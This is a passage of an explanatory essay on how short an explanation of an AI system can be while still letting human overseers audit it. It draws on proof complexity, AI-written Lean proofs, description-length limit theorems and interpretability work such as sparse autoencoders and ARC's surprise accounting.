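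The limits on size probably don't carry over either. Most participants were members of the public who had a few minutes with unfamiliar material. A specialist who works on one system for months can learn far more than seven clauses about it, just as mathematicians learn to follow proofs that are hundreds of pages long.

People would probably still miss a model's mistakes if its explanation were too long to audit, since those who overlook an absurd price when shown two weights are unlikely to do better with two million. It is less clear that confidence would keep rising with length, because a reader reassured by 115 words may be suspicious of a million pages.

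A more relevant experiment would plant faults in an explanation thousands of lines long, give it to people who oversee such systems, and let them use search tools for several days. The researchers would also have to vary the explanation's length while keeping it equally well organised. Otherwise they could not tell whether people missed a fault because there was too much to read or because they didn't know where to look.

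## Is the obstacle length or missing structure?

People may miss a fault in an explanation because it is long or because it is badly organised, and the two causes are hard to separate in experiments. Logicians can separate them more easily because they can fix a set of rules, prove how long the shortest proof of a statement must be, and then change the rules. In several famous cases, a proof too long for anyone to write shrinks to a few pages once people may define new terms or use lemmas, which are intermediate results proved once and then cited by name. So an explanation may be long only because its author lacked a useful concept. But people have failed for decades to understand some fairly short proofs, so shortness alone isn't always enough.

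### Pigeons and holes

If 11 pigeons fly into 10 holes, at least two must share a hole. This is the pigeonhole principle, and it is obvious to people. A program that handles only yes-or-no statements needs a separate statement for each pigeon and hole, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7". It also needs a list of conditions that every pigeon is in some hole and that no two pigeons are in the same one. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, that makes 110 statements and 561 conditions. To prove this case, the program has to show that no combination of yes and no answers meets all 561 conditions.

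Resolution is a proof method with a single rule. If one condition requires "A or B" and another requires "not A, or C", then "B or C" must hold. A program applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. Doubling the number of holes roughly squares the length, so the proofs soon become too long for any computer.

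Stephen Cook had already avoided this problem in 1976 by letting the program define new statements. Suppose 11 pigeons did have separate places in 10 holes. If we remove pigeon 11 and close hole 10, any other pigeon in hole 10 can move to the hole pigeon 11 left, so 10 pigeons now have separate places in 9 holes. Cook's new statements describe where each pigeon is after the move. For example, pigeon 3 is now in hole 7 if it was there before, or if it was in hole 10 and pigeon 11 was in hole 7. After nine rounds, two pigeons have separate places in one hole, which is impossible. The length of this proof grows with the fourth power of the number of holes, so doubling the number of holes makes the proof only about 16 times as long.

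The new statements add no assumptions, because anyone could rewrite them in terms of the old ones. But each mentions three statements from the round before, so one from the ninth round would expand into 3⁹ = 19,683 mentions of the originals. Cook's proof is also easier to understand, because someone who has followed one round can see why the principle holds for a million pigeons.

### Boolos's curious inference

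George Boolos described a more extreme case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It uses a function *f* of two whole numbers with three rules:

- *f*(*n*, 1) = 2
- *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2
- *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))

*f*(1, 4) is 8, *f*(2, 4) is 16 and *f*(3, 4) is 65,536. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with 65,536 twos in it. A tower of only five twos is a number with 19,729 digits.

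Suppose that the number 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. Then *f*(5, 5) must have the property, since one could count up from 1 to reach it. But Boolos showed that in first-order logic, which allows general statements about numbers but not about properties of numbers, the number of symbols in any proof of this is at least the value of that tower of 65,536 twos.

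Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties, which shortens the proof to about a page. A number is "reachable" if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from one number to the next. Boolos's short proof shows that *f*(*n*, *x*) is reachable whenever *n* and *x* are. Since 5 is reachable, so is *f*(5, 5), and this proves that it has the property in question without counting up to it.

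The short proof requires a reader to accept reasoning about all properties at once. Some philosophers, most famously W. V. Quine, thought that such reasoning, though presented as logic, assumes a good deal of set theory. Most mathematicians accept it without hesitation, but an auditor who wants to assume as little as possible might not.

### What happens without lemmas

This effect appears even when the logic stays the same. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in standard systems of logic, one can remove every lemma from a proof, roughly by copying the lemma's own proof into each place that cites it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts how much longer this can make a proof. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that in the worst case the length grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Boolos gave an example in 1984 in which a first-order proof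 takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

Even a simple chain of lemmas can become far too long to read without citations. Suppose a proof consists of 30 lemmas of five lines each, and each lemma after the first cites the one before it twice. The proof is 150 lines long and takes half an hour to read at 300 lines an hour. If every citation were replaced by a full copy of the cited lemma, the proof would have about 5.4 billion lines and take about 9,000 working years to read.

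In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated how long each entry in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, would be with every reference expanded into basic terms. One theorem in algebraic geometry would contain about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. Each extra layer of definitions roughly doubles the expanded length of a typical entry, but the entries as written usually stay around 50 to 120 tokens (words and symbols), however many layers they build on. Aksenov and colleagues compare this to decimal notation, which represents a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes.

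Lemmas do more than save space, though. Aryal examined the claims that authors prove partway through a proof and found that 74% of those in Mathlib are used only once. If a claim has a proof of *p* steps and the author uses it *u* times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter only when

(*u* − 1) × *p* > *u* + 1

For a ten-step claim, two uses are enough. With one use, the left side is zero, so the claim makes the proof slightly longer. Mathlib's contributors presumably keep such claims because they help readers see where the argument is going.

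### Modularity

Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher, has tried to explain why mathematicians organise their work this way. In *Mathematics and language* (2015) and *Modularity in Mathematics* (2020), he compared mathematics with well-designed software. A system is modular if it consists of smaller parts that interact only in limited ways. Programmers value modularity because it lets them understand, test or replace one part without studying the rest. Avigad argues that mathematicians get similar benefits from good definitions.

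*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) gives an example from the Mathlib library, which constructs the real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions. But outside a few files, every proof relies only on a handful of basic facts about real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic. Someone checking a theorem in calculus never has to think about the sequences, and the library's maintainers could replace the construction without changing the calculus proofs.

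Suppose the same 500-node section about chest pain appears in 60 places in the hospital's 50,000-node decision tree. If the designers name that section and store it once, the tree shrinks to 20,560 nodes, counting one node for each of the 60 references. The larger benefit is for the nurse who wants to know whether a patient with chest pain could be rated low-risk. She can read the section once, in an hour and 40 minutes, instead of spending 100 hours on the 60 copies. She must still confirm that every patient with chest pain reaches that section.

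Modularity can also hide faults. A reader who relies on a part without opening it needs an accurate description of what it does. If the description omits that the fever rule expects temperatures in Fahrenheit, she is less likely to check the units when the software looks neat.

### A short proof that nobody understands

In January 2000 Stephen Wolfram used a theorem-proving program to show that a single equation is enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false:

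((*a*·*b*)·*c*)·(*a*·((*a*·*c*)·*a*)) = *c*

Here *a*·*b* is false when *a* and *b* are both true, and true otherwise. Trying all eight combinations of true and false confirms that the equation holds. Deriving every other law from it is the hard part. According to Wolfram's *Who Can Understand the Proof*, the program's proof has 307 steps, and its longest lemma has 60 symbols. Just proving that *a*·*b* = *b*·*a* takes 104 steps. Each step combines two earlier equations by substitution.

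At ten minutes a step, a patient student could check the proof in about 51 hours, so it is surveyable and an auditor could check it without trouble. But Wolfram writes that nobody has made much progress in understanding it in a quarter of a century, and he has publicly challenged people to do so.

The proof consists of lemmas, and later steps cite some of them many times, so a lack of lemmas isn't the problem. Among the most heavily used, Wolfram recognised only *a*·*b* = *b*·*a*. The others do not seem to appear in the mathematical literature. People could name and memorise them, but Wolfram sees little point unless they connect to ideas that are useful elsewhere. Cook's new statements, by contrast, described where a pigeon is after a move.

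This is one proof of one theorem, and a better proof may exist. It still shows that a proof can be short and full of lemmas without giving a reader any idea why the result is true.

### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

An explanation can also be short because it leaves most of the work to the reader. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of that work called logical depth. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description, written as a program. A slightly longer program might run much faster, so his precise definition uses the fastest program at most *s* bits longer than the shortest, for a chosen *s*.

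Deep objects have short descriptions but take a long time to compute from them. A million zeros have little depth because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million random digits also have little depth, because their shortest description is the list itself, which a computer only has to copy out.

Chess endgame tables are a good example. A short program can list every checkmate, then mark the positions from which a player can force one in one move, in two moves, and so on. In 2012, researchers in Moscow used a supercomputer to do this for endings with up to seven pieces. Their tables take up about 140 terabytes, and in one position the winning side needs more than 500 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of a similar 262-move win that a grandmaster would play such an ending no better than a beginner.

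One could explain why a chess position is won by giving the rules and the instruction to search. That explanation is correct and fits on a few pages. But if one pawn were moved to the next square, a person who had only that explanation would have to repeat the search or look the position up to tell whether it was still won. For king and rook against king, people know a method that spares them the search. Nobody has found one for most of the very long wins, and there may not be one.

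### How machines organise their proofs

Developers usually train AI systems to write Lean proofs by rewarding them when Lean accepts the proof. Until recently, few rewarded them for organising the proof well.

Heather Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, compared several AI-written proofs with her own rewrites. One problem asks for the value of 3*x*²*y*² when *x* and *y* are integers and *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Macbeth's proof shows that *y*² is at most 517, concludes that *y* lies between −22 and 22, and then checks every case. She found that much of the text in the AI-written proofs was irrelevant, because the systems did by hand what Lean's automatic tools could have done. She recommends proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm for a clearly defined job, and says that for people such proofs are "hard to write but easy to read".

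Her rewrite is easy to follow, but it leaves the computer to check 45 values of *y*. A contestant would more likely notice that the equation can be written as (3*x*² + 1)(*y*² − 10) = 507. Since 507 is 3 × 13², and 3*x*² + 1 is never a multiple of 3, the first bracket can only be 1, 13 or 169. Only 13 works, which gives *x*² = 4, *y*² = 49 and an answer of 588. A reader who has seen this factoring knows how to begin if the 517 changes, instead of knowing only to run another case check.

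The faults that Macbeth noticed also show up in large collections. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-written Lean libraries with Mathlib and two other human-reviewed libraries. The AI-written libraries average between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims inside each proof, where no other proof can cite them, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-reviewed libraries. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37% of their definitions and theorems as private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-reviewed libraries.

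The purpose of the code explains some of this. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89 intermediate claims each, close to the figure for the AI-written libraries. But only 3.3% of the archive's entries are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in the share of private entries.

Aryal studied the AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 and found that 40% of them are longer with their intermediate claims than without, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The AI systems also missed chances to shorten proofs by proving a repeated piece once. They achieved 31% of the possible reduction, compared with 73% in Mathlib. The gap narrows to 55% against 86% among proofs that use no automatic tools. A claim that lengthens a proof may still help a reader, which counting steps can't measure, and Aryal thinks most such claims in Mathlib do help.

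*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a related pattern in proofs of Euclid's propositions. According to Asher and Pellegrino's summary, language models' proofs cite definitions and postulates far more often than human proofs do. Removing lemmas from a proof has a similar effect, because the argument keeps returning to the foundations.

### The discarded sphere-packing code

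In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved how to pack equal balls as densely as possible in eight dimensions. A group of mathematicians was writing a Lean version of her proof when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written one in February 2026. The group kept working on its own version and at first tried to clean up the company's code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was more trouble than it was worth. The group threw the code away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

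Aryal's measurements fit this account. Math, Inc.'s code achieved only 14% of the possible reduction in length, the lowest share of any collection in the study, and half of its proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without. But Avigad and colleagues are not neutral, since they accuse the company of trying to "hijack" the project. Nobody has published a detailed comparison of the two versions.

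They argue more broadly that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. No one seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem or Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirming them again added almost nothing. The value had to come from definitions and lemmas that mathematicians could use in later work. In the essay, they even say that a poor formalization of known results is worse than none, partly because it could discourage people from producing a good one.

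They make an exception for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, where the written argument was mostly incomprehensible but the Lean code gave people good reason to believe the result. Similarly, a hospital that wants a guarantee about its software mainly needs to know whether the guarantee is true. It can tolerate a badly organised proof until someone changes the software. Then a person or an AI system has to work out which parts of the proof still apply.

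### Are shorter proofs clearer?

AI systems can shorten bloated proofs written by other AI systems. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to do this. The model generates many shorter versions of a proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model starts again from the shortest valid one. In one case, it cut the proof of a university competition problem from 1,097 tokens to 76.

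Newer tools work differently. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general-purpose model a library of about 9,000 rewriting strategies. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) uses fixed rules to delete unused steps and replace long ones. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of a proof that would make good lemmas, and is not designed to shorten proofs.

| Tool | Proofs | Reduction in length |
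|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | miniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 87% |
| ProofOptimizer | PutnamBench (university competition) | 57% |
| ProofOptimizer | 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 49% |
| Lean Refactor | Competition problems | over 70% |
| Lean Refactor | Research projects | over 20% |
| LeanPolish | miniF2F | 27.5% |
| LeanPolish | Part of Mathlib | 0.27% |
| Proof-Refactor | PutnamBench | 6.5% |
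| Proof-Refactor | 2025 Putnam competition | 4.5% |

The tools started from different proofs and didn't all measure length the same way, so the table can't be used to rank them. But LeanPolish removed almost nothing from Mathlib, which suggests that much of what it removed elsewhere was waste that human reviewers would have caught.

It is uncertain whether the shorter proofs are also easier to understand. Gu and colleagues measured length, running time and how useful the shorter proofs were for training other models, but they did not test human readers. Bourigault explicitly does not claim that LeanPolish's proofs are easier to read. *ImProver 2* (2026) presents another system for improving proofs. Shorter length is one of the system's goals, but the paper describes length as a proxy for quality that reviewers have not validated.

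The LeanPolish tool mostly tidied proofs and rarely gave them new structure. About 52% of its edits deleted steps that did nothing, which must help a reader a little. Nearly all the rest replaced one step with a shorter one, often a call to an automatic tool. Only 0.8% combined repeated facts into a shared one.

Shortening can also make a proof deeper in Bennett's sense. Gu and colleagues found that some of their shortened proofs ran much more slowly than the originals. This was usually because the model had replaced a quick argument with a brief instruction to try every case, which left the reader without the argument.

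Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that structure and length can vary separately. On the 2025 Putnam problems, their system removed 4.5% of the words, while a strong general-purpose coding agent removed 8.3%. Yet an AI judge gave the system's proofs a higher average score for readability, 4.26 against 3.99. The test favoured the system, because the scoring guide rewards useful lemmas, which the system was built to add. On 28 problems, people also chose which version was better, and the judge agreed with them 75% of the time.

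## How short can an explanation be and still be accurate?

Proofs and explanations can only be shortened so far. Computer scientists measure this limit by the length of the shortest program that reproduces a system's behaviour exactly, which is called the behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million random digits has a much higher complexity than a string of a million zeros.

An overseer who accepts some mistakes can use an explanation shorter than this limit. Theorems about the trade-off between length and accuracy limit complete explanations, and some researchers conclude that nobody will ever fully explain an advanced AI system. The theorems show much less about how accurate a short, incomplete explanation can be.

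### A rule with exceptions

Suppose the hospital replaces its decision tree with software that reads a form of ten yes-or-no questions and decides whether the patient should see a doctor immediately. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the form, so a table of the software's answers takes 1,024 bits, one for each way.

Suppose someone finds a 60-bit rule that matches the software on all but 12 forms. Identifying each of those forms takes 10 bits, one for each question. The rule and its exceptions therefore take about 60 + 12 × 10 = 180 bits, which is enough to rebuild the whole table.

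Jorma Rissanen proposed a general version of this in 1978, the minimum description length principle, as a way to choose between theories of the same data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Here the rule is the model, and the exceptions are the data it leaves unexplained. The best explanation has the smallest total. If the clause "unless the patient is under five" takes 15 bits and accounts for four of the exceptions, adding it cuts the total from 180 bits to 155. If it accounts for only one, the total rises to 185, so listing that form as an exception without giving a reason is shorter.

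| What the overseer reads | Bits | Forms it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,024 | 0 |
| Rule and all 12 exceptions | 180 | 0 |
| Rule and 11 exceptions | 170 | 1 |
| Rule alone | 60 | 12 |

An overseer who reads only the rule is wrong about 1.2% of forms. The share of patients she is wrong about may be very different, because some combinations of answers are much more common than others. The 12 forms she gets wrong might cover one patient in five or almost none.

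Every exception also adds the same 10 bits to the total, however much harm it does. One exception might send a patient with a sprained ankle to a doctor too early, while another leaves a patient with chest pain in the waiting room. The rule describes what the software usually does, so a fault may well be among the exceptions.

### Nobody can compute the shortest length

Engineers usually can't find out how close an explanation is to the limit, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. But that short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So an engineer can prove that a system has a short explanation by producing one, but years of failing to find one don't prove that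 none exists.

The shortest length also depends on the language. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the standard result that switching programming languages changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. Rao considers this amount negligible for sufficiently complex systems, but a translator may be thousands of bits long, which is significant for a 180-bit explanation. People also have to learn a new language before they can read it. A nurse reads "fever" as one chunk, but someone who has never heard the word needs a definition first.

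Even in one language, the shortest code may be hard for people to read. The order of the 12 exceptions doesn't matter, so a code could save about 29 bits by replacing the list with a single large number, but no nurse could read the exceptions from it.

For neural networks, the obvious measure of length is the number of parameters. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this as one description language among many, in which length is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits needed to store each. A model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes 56 billion bits.

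But this is only an upper bound, because many settings of the weights produce nearly the same outputs. If a weight works equally well anywhere between 0.01 and 0.02, nobody needs to record its fifth decimal place. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by rounding their weights, until performance fell by a set amount. The amount they could compress a model closely tracked an estimate of how much its weights can change without much effect on performance. They also note that a network that has memorised its training data should need more of its weights than one that has learned a general solution.

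Compression of this kind lowers the upper bound without making the network any easier to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the same point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but not obviously a better way to understand the contents.

### What the limit theorems prove

Rao's main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than a system must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation matched the system on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the system. It would then be shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible.

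This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it guarantees only one error. If an accurate explanation of the hospital's software needs at least 180 bits, the 170-bit explanation in the table must be wrong somewhere, and it is wrong on one form out of 1,024.

Rao also makes a stronger claim about random systems, which is false as stated. According to Rao, if the hospital had filled in the table by tossing coins, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table would almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the forms. But an explanation that copied the first 1,000 answers and gave "no" for the other 24 would be wrong on only about 12 forms.

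The method of proof, which relies on counting, works for explanations up to about a sixth of the table's length, or 170 bits here. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁷¹ explanations of 170 bits or less, so for nearly every random table, even the best of these explanations gets at least a quarter of the forms wrong. For the hospital's software, the best one gets one form wrong. The accuracy of a short explanation therefore depends on how much pattern there is in the system's behaviour, and trained systems have a good deal because they learned from patterns in data.

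Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, even for systems whose output changes gradually. If the software used ten measurements and someone split each into ten ranges, a table with one score for each combination would have 10 billion entries. This shows that a table of that size is enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. Rao offers a second theorem to show that long explanations are necessary, but software that gives every patient the same score is a counterexample, because its output changes as gradually as possible and one line explains it completely.

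Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at once. The main theorem shows that the error can't be zero, but not that it has to be large. Rao's proof measures error by its largest value on any single input. That is sensible when one mistake could kill someone, but for yes-or-no answers it scores an explanation with one error the same as one that is wrong every time.

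Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may ask for the impossible by requiring both "sufficient transparency" and accuracy, but transparency can be sufficient without being complete. Rao's advice that regulators should state how much error they will accept is sound whether or not one accepts the theorems.

Suzuki and Wang have the more careful result. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the system will give each possible answer. They prove that, apart from small corrections:

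surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

All three are measured in bits. The surprise is low when the system gives the right answer a high probability. A probability of 1/2 is one bit of surprise, 1/4 is two and 1/8 is three. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question.

The proof builds a program that outputs the right answer. A completely faithful explanation provides the system's probabilities, which are enough to design a code that gives likely answers short codewords. The codeword for the right answer is about as long as the system's surprise at that answer. Together, the explanation and the codeword produce the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces it. If the system performs well, the codeword is short, so the explanation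 has to be long when the answers are complex.

For a single question, the inequality sets a weak limit. A program can always print the answer word for word, so the complexity of a 500-word answer is never much more than 500 words, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. The limit is also weak when the surprise is nearly as large as the complexity, because the explanation then has to supply almost nothing.

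The limit is stronger if we treat many questions as one long question. Suppose a system answers a million unrelated yes-or-no questions of fact and gives each right answer a probability of 99%. If nobody can work out the answers from the questions, the answers have a complexity of about a million bits. Their total surprise is only about 14,500 bits, so a completely faithful explanation needs at least 985,000 bits, or about 140,000 characters of plain text, the length of a short book. It has to be this long because it must contain the facts stored in the system.

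Nobody can calculate the complexity of the tasks that real chatbots perform. Suzuki and Wang argue that it is probably high because no computer produced good text until very large models arrived. That is reasonable evidence, but it concerns what people have managed to build rather than what is possible. Their theorem sets no limit on computing time, so the shortest explanation it allows might take centuries to run, and one that people can use may have to be longer.

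### Explaining a single property

An overseer can judge whether a chatbot reveals private data without knowing a million facts. Similarly, the hospital may only want to know whether its software ever makes a patient with chest pain wait. Suppose the rule sends everyone with chest pain straight to a doctor, and none of the 12 exceptions has chest pain ticked. Those two facts answer the question exactly, in far fewer than 180 bits. If three of the exceptions have it ticked, the overseer needs to know those three and can ignore the other nine.

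The limit theorems don't rule this out, because they concern explanations of all of a system's outputs. Rao proposes requirements for specific purposes, which would specify the relevant inputs, the largest acceptable error on them and the kinds of explanation that qualify. The hospital could allow no errors on the 512 forms with chest pain ticked and accept some on the rest. Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend explaining the behaviour that matters for a system's use. They also recommend designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

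Such an explanation, like a safety specification, covers only the harms that someone thought to ask about. The short answer may also depend on a long check, since a person or program must have gone through all 512 forms to confirm that none is an exception.

### Description length as a goal

Some interpretability researchers use description length to choose between explanations of neural networks. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the numbers inside a model into a small set of active "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, people can recognise what each feature means.

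*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures an explanation's length by the number of bits needed to send it as a message. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer of the early language model GPT-2 produces 768 numbers. Sending them at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A sparse autoencoder instead represents them with about 65 active features out of 25,000. Identifying each active feature takes about 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, for a total of 1,405 bits.

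At the other extreme, the dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that each text activates only one entry. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, apparently by multiplying two numbers that its formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. Even with this correction, the ordinary sparse autoencoder has the shortest message.

The comparison favours the autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the original numbers. The 1,405 bits also leave out the dictionary. This makes sense for a computer, which needs the dictionary once and can then use it for any amount of text, but a person has to learn what the features mean. At one line per feature and 300 lines an hour, reading the dictionary would take about 83 hours.

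A reader also has to be able to understand the features one at a time, because 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require the explanation of several features together to be the sum of their separate explanations, which shortness alone doesn't guarantee.

Minimising description length has an advantage over the more common goal of minimising the number of active features. Suppose the dictionary already has features for "fever" and "chest pain". Adding a third for "fever with chest pain" means that one feature is active instead of two when both occur, so the common goal always favours adding it, whereas minimising description length favours it only if the two occur together often enough.

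Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reproduced images of handwritten digits equally well. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share. Autoencoders with fewer active features mostly learned near-copies of whole digits, and those with more learned small fragments. A person might also describe a digit by its strokes, but handwritten digits are much simpler than language.

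Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the idea to a network's weights, splitting them into components that add up to the original weights. They want each component to be as simple as possible, and the network to need as few of them as possible for any one input. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers, those weights should form one component, and removing it should make no difference when the input has nothing to do with the sky. They recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors.

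Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They also made the test harder. If an explanation implies that certain components don't matter for an input, the method searches for the combination of removals that would change the output most, because removing components at random could easily miss a rare but harmful combination. They then used what they had learned to hand-edit the part of the model that helps predict emotions. The model is still about 15,000 times smaller than Mistral Large 4.

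Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a mathematical framework for methods like these. They start from the two-part sum of the explanation's length and the information needed to correct its errors. They then set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than just minimising the total. This is an improvement for an overseer, because she can set a strict limit for dangerous inputs instead of accepting a dangerous error to save a few bits.

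They also separate the effort of writing down a network's parts and connections from the effort of relating those parts to ideas a person already has. Compression helps only if it saves more of the first than it adds to the second. Wolfram's proof of Boolean algebra is fairly short, so writing it down takes little effort, but relating it to familiar ideas takes a great deal because almost none of its lemmas mean anything to mathematicians.

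Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires already knowing how to rank networks by how easy they are to interpret, which is the hard part.

### Could some systems be beyond explanation?

All of these methods assume that a network contains something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption "explanatory optimism". The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The assumption fails if a system depends heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into terms people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs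 at least the weak form to be true, but they don't argue that it is. They also don't specify which systems it covers or how to measure "most".

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a system that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. It could report all 100 with their weights, which would not be very useful, or name the top one or two and leave out the others that also contributed.

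He supports this with a counting argument: there are too few short strings to represent all the long ones, so no method can compress everything without losing information. But this doesn't show that the decisions of AI systems can't be compressed. Something incompressible may also be short enough for anyone to read, like a string of twenty random digits. If the mortgage decision were a simple weighted sum of the 100 facts, an auditor could check it in an afternoon, and could find out whether the applicant's ethnicity counted by reading a single weight.

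Yampolskiy's argument about comprehension is harder to dismiss. He points out that one can turn any AI system into a huge decision tree, but that this only makes it "human-readable not human-understandable". He adds that correct decisions can have arbitrarily long justifications, and very long chess endgame wins are real examples. These wins don't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism, though, because that claim covers only systems that have learned general knowledge which could explain their behaviour, and the tables of winning moves come from exhaustive search.

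Yampolskiy's claim and weak optimism could both be true, since he claims only that some decisions can't be explained with complete accuracy. The hospital's rule explains nearly 99% of the software's answers, which would usually count as "most". An overseer needs to know whether the rest include anything dangerous, and neither view settles that.

It would also be hard to show that a system uses alien concepts, because no general method can establish that a shorter description of a network doesn't exist. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, researchers will find this out when their attempts to compress it fail. But after a failed attempt, researchers can't know whether the network is beyond human understanding or they just haven't found the right way to describe it.

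## How long are the explanations we have of neural networks?

Researchers have more or less fully explained a neural network with 32 weights, but have so far failed to do the same for one with 432. In language models, which have billions of weights, they have explained parts of particular behaviours. Understanding the explanation of a single answer can take a person hours.

### Surprise accounting

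The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, judges an explanation by how much it leaves to coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives this formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures the coincidences that someone has to point out without explaining. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to a person who knows about those coincidences. Both are measured in bits, so noticing a one-in-two coincidence adds one bit. Their sum is much like the two-part description length of a rule and its exceptions.

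ARC's example is a circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, and the problem is to explain why.

| What someone has noticed | Cost of noticing (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
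| The lower half always gives the opposite of the upper half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Someone who has noticed no structure in the circuit would treat each output as a coin toss, so explaining 256 TRUEs in a row would take 256 bits. Noticing that the circuit ends in an OR gate makes each TRUE less surprising, because an OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. The full explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always disagree, so one of them must be TRUE. It takes 23 bits because it depends on 15 matches between the places where NOT gates could go, seven matches between ANDs and ORs, and the final OR.

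ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Keeping the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is 10 bits of selection. When the total matches the amount of selection, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a table of facts can be a good enough explanation of a network that memorised them, if nobody can find one with a lower total.

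An explanation can total many bits and still be easy to read. A person can describe in one sentence how the two halves of the circuit are related, however many gates they contain, but every extra gate adds bits to the total.

### From 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a few stored values after each. Each stored value is the output of a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

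The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. If the numbers are 5 and then 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position.

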